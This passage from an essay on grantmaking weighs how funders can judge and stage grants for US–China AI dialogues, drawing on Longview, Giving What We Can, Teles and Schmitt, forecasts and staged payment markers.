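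Hits-based giving also requires many bets. If each bet has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a donor who makes five has a 59 per cent chance of no successes, while a donor who makes 30 has only a 4 per cent chance. *Most donors get risk wrong* recommends that most donors make risky gifts mainly through funds that make enough grants to survive a high failure rate. Five meetings of one dialogue are not five independent bets, because they all depend on the same organiser and many of the same guests.

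Karnofsky accepted that some good grants would appeal mostly to his staff's friends, but he wanted staff to disclose these relationships and look for the best counterarguments. In a field as small as AI dialogues, a funder may still struggle to tell whether a grant is an overlooked opportunity or just an idea that its staff and their friends like.

### Asking for a case that outsiders can inspect

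One of the Emerging Challenges Fund's formal tests was whether a project would appeal to many kinds of donor. Longview Philanthropy called this having a "legible theory of impact". The test didn't rule out Pacific Forum's US–China meetings, because donors didn't need to hear what anyone said to understand why talks about nuclear weapons might help.

In 2023, Giving What We Can, a charity that advises people on where to donate, recommended Longview's fund to donors in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023). It also planned to give Longview's fund half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Townsend's team had only about ten researcher-days for each organisation it evaluated, and saw only part of the reasoning behind many grants.

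The team looked closely at one technical grant, for which Longview had consulted two independent advisers, planned a follow-up and made funding conditional on how the project did in its first year. Townsend found no serious gap in the reasoning, but he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. This is a basic weakness of legibility, because an outsider can check that an argument makes sense but may not be able to check that it's true. For example, a proposal for a dialogue might depend on the organiser's claim that one Chinese participant briefs a senior official every month, which nobody else can confirm.

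Giving What We Can wasn't very independent of the fund, either. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it and written its public reports, and the two organisations belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend disclosed all this, and Giving What We Can gave up the communications work during the evaluation. He also acknowledged that the public reports had left out the downsides Longview discussed internally, so donors who read them got a more one-sided case than the grantmakers had.

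Forecasts are a better check if someone scores them. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes recommendations that include the best case against each grant and numerical predictions of its results. But Townsend found forecasts were optional, and Longview checked their accuracy only when it renewed a grant. Funders tend to renew grants that went well, so checking only at renewal will make a grantmaker's record look better than it is. For one older grant, Townsend's team checked the predictions itself and found the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected.

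Townsend recognised that preferring legible projects could exclude better ones that are hard to explain. In practice, this approach overlaps with hits-based giving. Longview lists hits-based giving among its principles, and Coefficient asks for legible outputs.

### Judging the organiser more than the meeting

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt suggest a way to choose grants without tracing the effects of each one. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), they compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Both had years of preparation, plenty of money and support from business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mostly luck, in which case a funder who copied the health care campaign's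 tactics would learn the wrong lesson.

Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should evaluate advocates more than individual acts of advocacy. A good organisation notices political changes, adapts to them and builds influence over many years. To judge this, an evaluator has to weigh what insiders say against their motives for saying it. Other organisations in the field usually know whom policymakers take seriously, but they may judge competitors too harshly and friends too generously. Teles and Schmitt also want funders to judge all their grants together, over as long a period as possible.

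Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admired their paper but noted that it had little data and few citations. Some evaluators objected in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field has more tools than randomised trials. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) uses a systematic evaluation of business advocacy in Tanzania to show how to assess both what advocates do and what they achieve. Relying on a trained evaluator's judgement is also risky, because someone who spends years close to grantees may come to like them, and outsiders can't easily check the evaluator's conclusions.

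Founders Pledge uses the phrase "elusive craft" in its advice on assessing organisers. It tells funders to consider a dialogue's subject, the organiser's convening power and the plan for getting the dialogue's ideas into policy. Teles and Schmitt's approach would change how a funder applies each criterion.

Founders Pledge disagrees that meeting matters much more than what people discuss. A funder should therefore ask how the organiser chooses subjects, as well as whether the next one is important. The main subject of IDAIS has changed from meeting to meeting. The organiser could be adapting to the technology or just following the news, and finding out who proposed each subject, and when, would help an evaluator tell which.

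A guest list can overstate an organiser's convening power, because famous scientists don't always have access to officials. An evaluator could ask officials whom they turn to for advice on AI, without mentioning the dialogue, and compare the answers with the list. Researchers at RAND, whom Founders Pledge cites, recommend inviting people of similar rank from the United States and China. If eminent Americans keep meeting junior Chinese researchers, the organiser probably has weak connections in China.

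Almost any organiser can write a plan for policy transfer that includes a trip to Washington, so funders learn more by asking which offices accepted briefings after earlier meetings and whether any of them wanted a second one.

### Evidence a funder can collect

An interviewer whom the organiser didn't choose can ask officials where they got an idea. Interviews work best when they start with an open question and mention the dialogue only at the end, because people may agree with a suggestion out of politeness. Officials also forget, and some may hide a dialogue's influence to protect themselves. The biggest problem is that the interviewer will reach far more officials in Washington than in Beijing, so donors will learn less about the Chinese government, which they have fewer other ways to influence.

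A researcher can also trace an idea through dated documents, as with the "black boxes" that scientists proposed in 1962 for monitoring nuclear tests. To make this easier, an organiser could leave a memo with a lawyer after each meeting, recording which ideas came up and who seemed to find them new. If an idea later appears in a government paper, the researcher can show that the participants discussed it first. But the participants and the government could both have taken it from an earlier source, and a stolen memo could endanger Chinese participants.

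Coincidental matches are also likely if the researcher looks for too many ideas. Suppose a statement contains 20 proposals, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming policy within three years without the dialogue's help. The chance that at least one will is 88 per cent. An organiser should therefore pick out one or two unusual proposals in advance.

Forecasts recorded before a meeting are most useful for fairly likely events, such as an official asking for a follow-up briefing within three months. If an organiser gives ten independent events a 30 per cent chance each and none happens, the organiser has probably misjudged the officials, because there would be only a 3 per cent chance of that result if the forecasts were accurate. If the ten events were major policy changes with a 2 per cent chance each, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none happened, so that result would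 reveal little about the organiser's judgement. Forecasts can test how well an organiser understands governments, but they can't show that a dialogue caused anything. Organisers can also look good by predicting easy events, so an independent forecaster should give odds on the same events for comparison.

Finally, a funder can compare experts who attended with those who turned down an invitation. Suppose both groups take a test on the other country's AI rules before the meeting and again six months later. The average score rises from 50 to 70 among those who attended and from 55 to 65 among those who declined, so the meeting may have added 10 points.

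But people who decline may be busier or more hostile to the other country, and might have learned less anyway. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because participants may pass on what they learned to colleagues who stayed at home. An organiser could fill the last few seats by lottery from equally suitable candidates, which would make the groups more alike but leave very few people to compare. Either way, the test measures experts' knowledge rather than the government actions the funder cares about.

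### A three-year grant released in stages

Ruhl leaves open how funders can promise money for several years and still hold organisers to account. One possibility is to release the money in stages. Suppose a funder sets aside $600,000 and agrees on these markers with the organiser before the first payment:

| Payment | When | Markers the organiser must meet |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | At the start | None |
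| $200,000 | After the first year | Ten guests are people whom officials say they consult; officials in both countries accept briefings; the organiser records forecasts before the meeting |
| $200,000 | After the second year | An official in each country can describe something specific they learned; a government office asks for further work; the forecasts prove reasonably accurate |

An outside reviewer, bound by the dialogue's confidentiality rules, checks the three markers each year. If the organiser meets at least two, the funder makes the next payment. Otherwise the grant ends. The funder also ends the grant at once if the organiser has concealed a donor or let participants pose as government envoys. After the third year, the organiser has to apply again, with evidence that the dialogue affected a decision or a government's plans.

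Teles and Schmitt warn that successful advocates treat their plans as loose guides and that early achievements can mislead. The organiser should therefore be able to replace a marker when circumstances change, as long as the reviewer agrees before the meeting.

Whether this saves money depends on how well the reviews separate good organisers from bad ones. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants have real access to officials. They pass each review 80 per cent of the time, the others pass 30 per cent, and each review costs $20,000. The funder would spend about $370,000 per applicant. A year of work by an organiser with real access would cost about $505,000, compared with $667,000 if the funder paid every applicant for three years without reviews. Of the organisers who passed both reviews, 75 per cent would have real access.

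But the funder would also drop 36 per cent of the good organisers before their third year. Staging also makes it harder for an organiser to hire, and Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence. A sudden cancellation could offend the Chinese hosts, though the funder could reduce that risk by setting aside enough money for one last meeting.

### Markers that reward publicity

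*Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) says that counting visits to policymakers is necessary but may reveal little about an advocate's influence on them. When funding depends on a count, organisers also have a reason to do more of whatever is counted, and public activity is the easiest to count. An organiser rewarded for signatures may weaken a statement until everyone is willing to sign it, and one rewarded for press coverage may invite celebrities instead of the people officials consult.

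Publicity can also destroy the result a funder wants. Suppose a Chinese official privately tells a participant that his ministry would accept outside checks on one kind of AI test, as long as nobody announces it. An organiser who has to show a result by December might put the idea in a public statement, and the ministry might then deny ever being interested.

The markers in the example leave out statements, signatures and newspaper articles for this reason. An organiser may still be tempted to seek publicity so that officials remember the dialogue when the reviewer calls. To protect participants, the reviewer could tell the funder only whether the organiser passed, but the funder would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the organiser.
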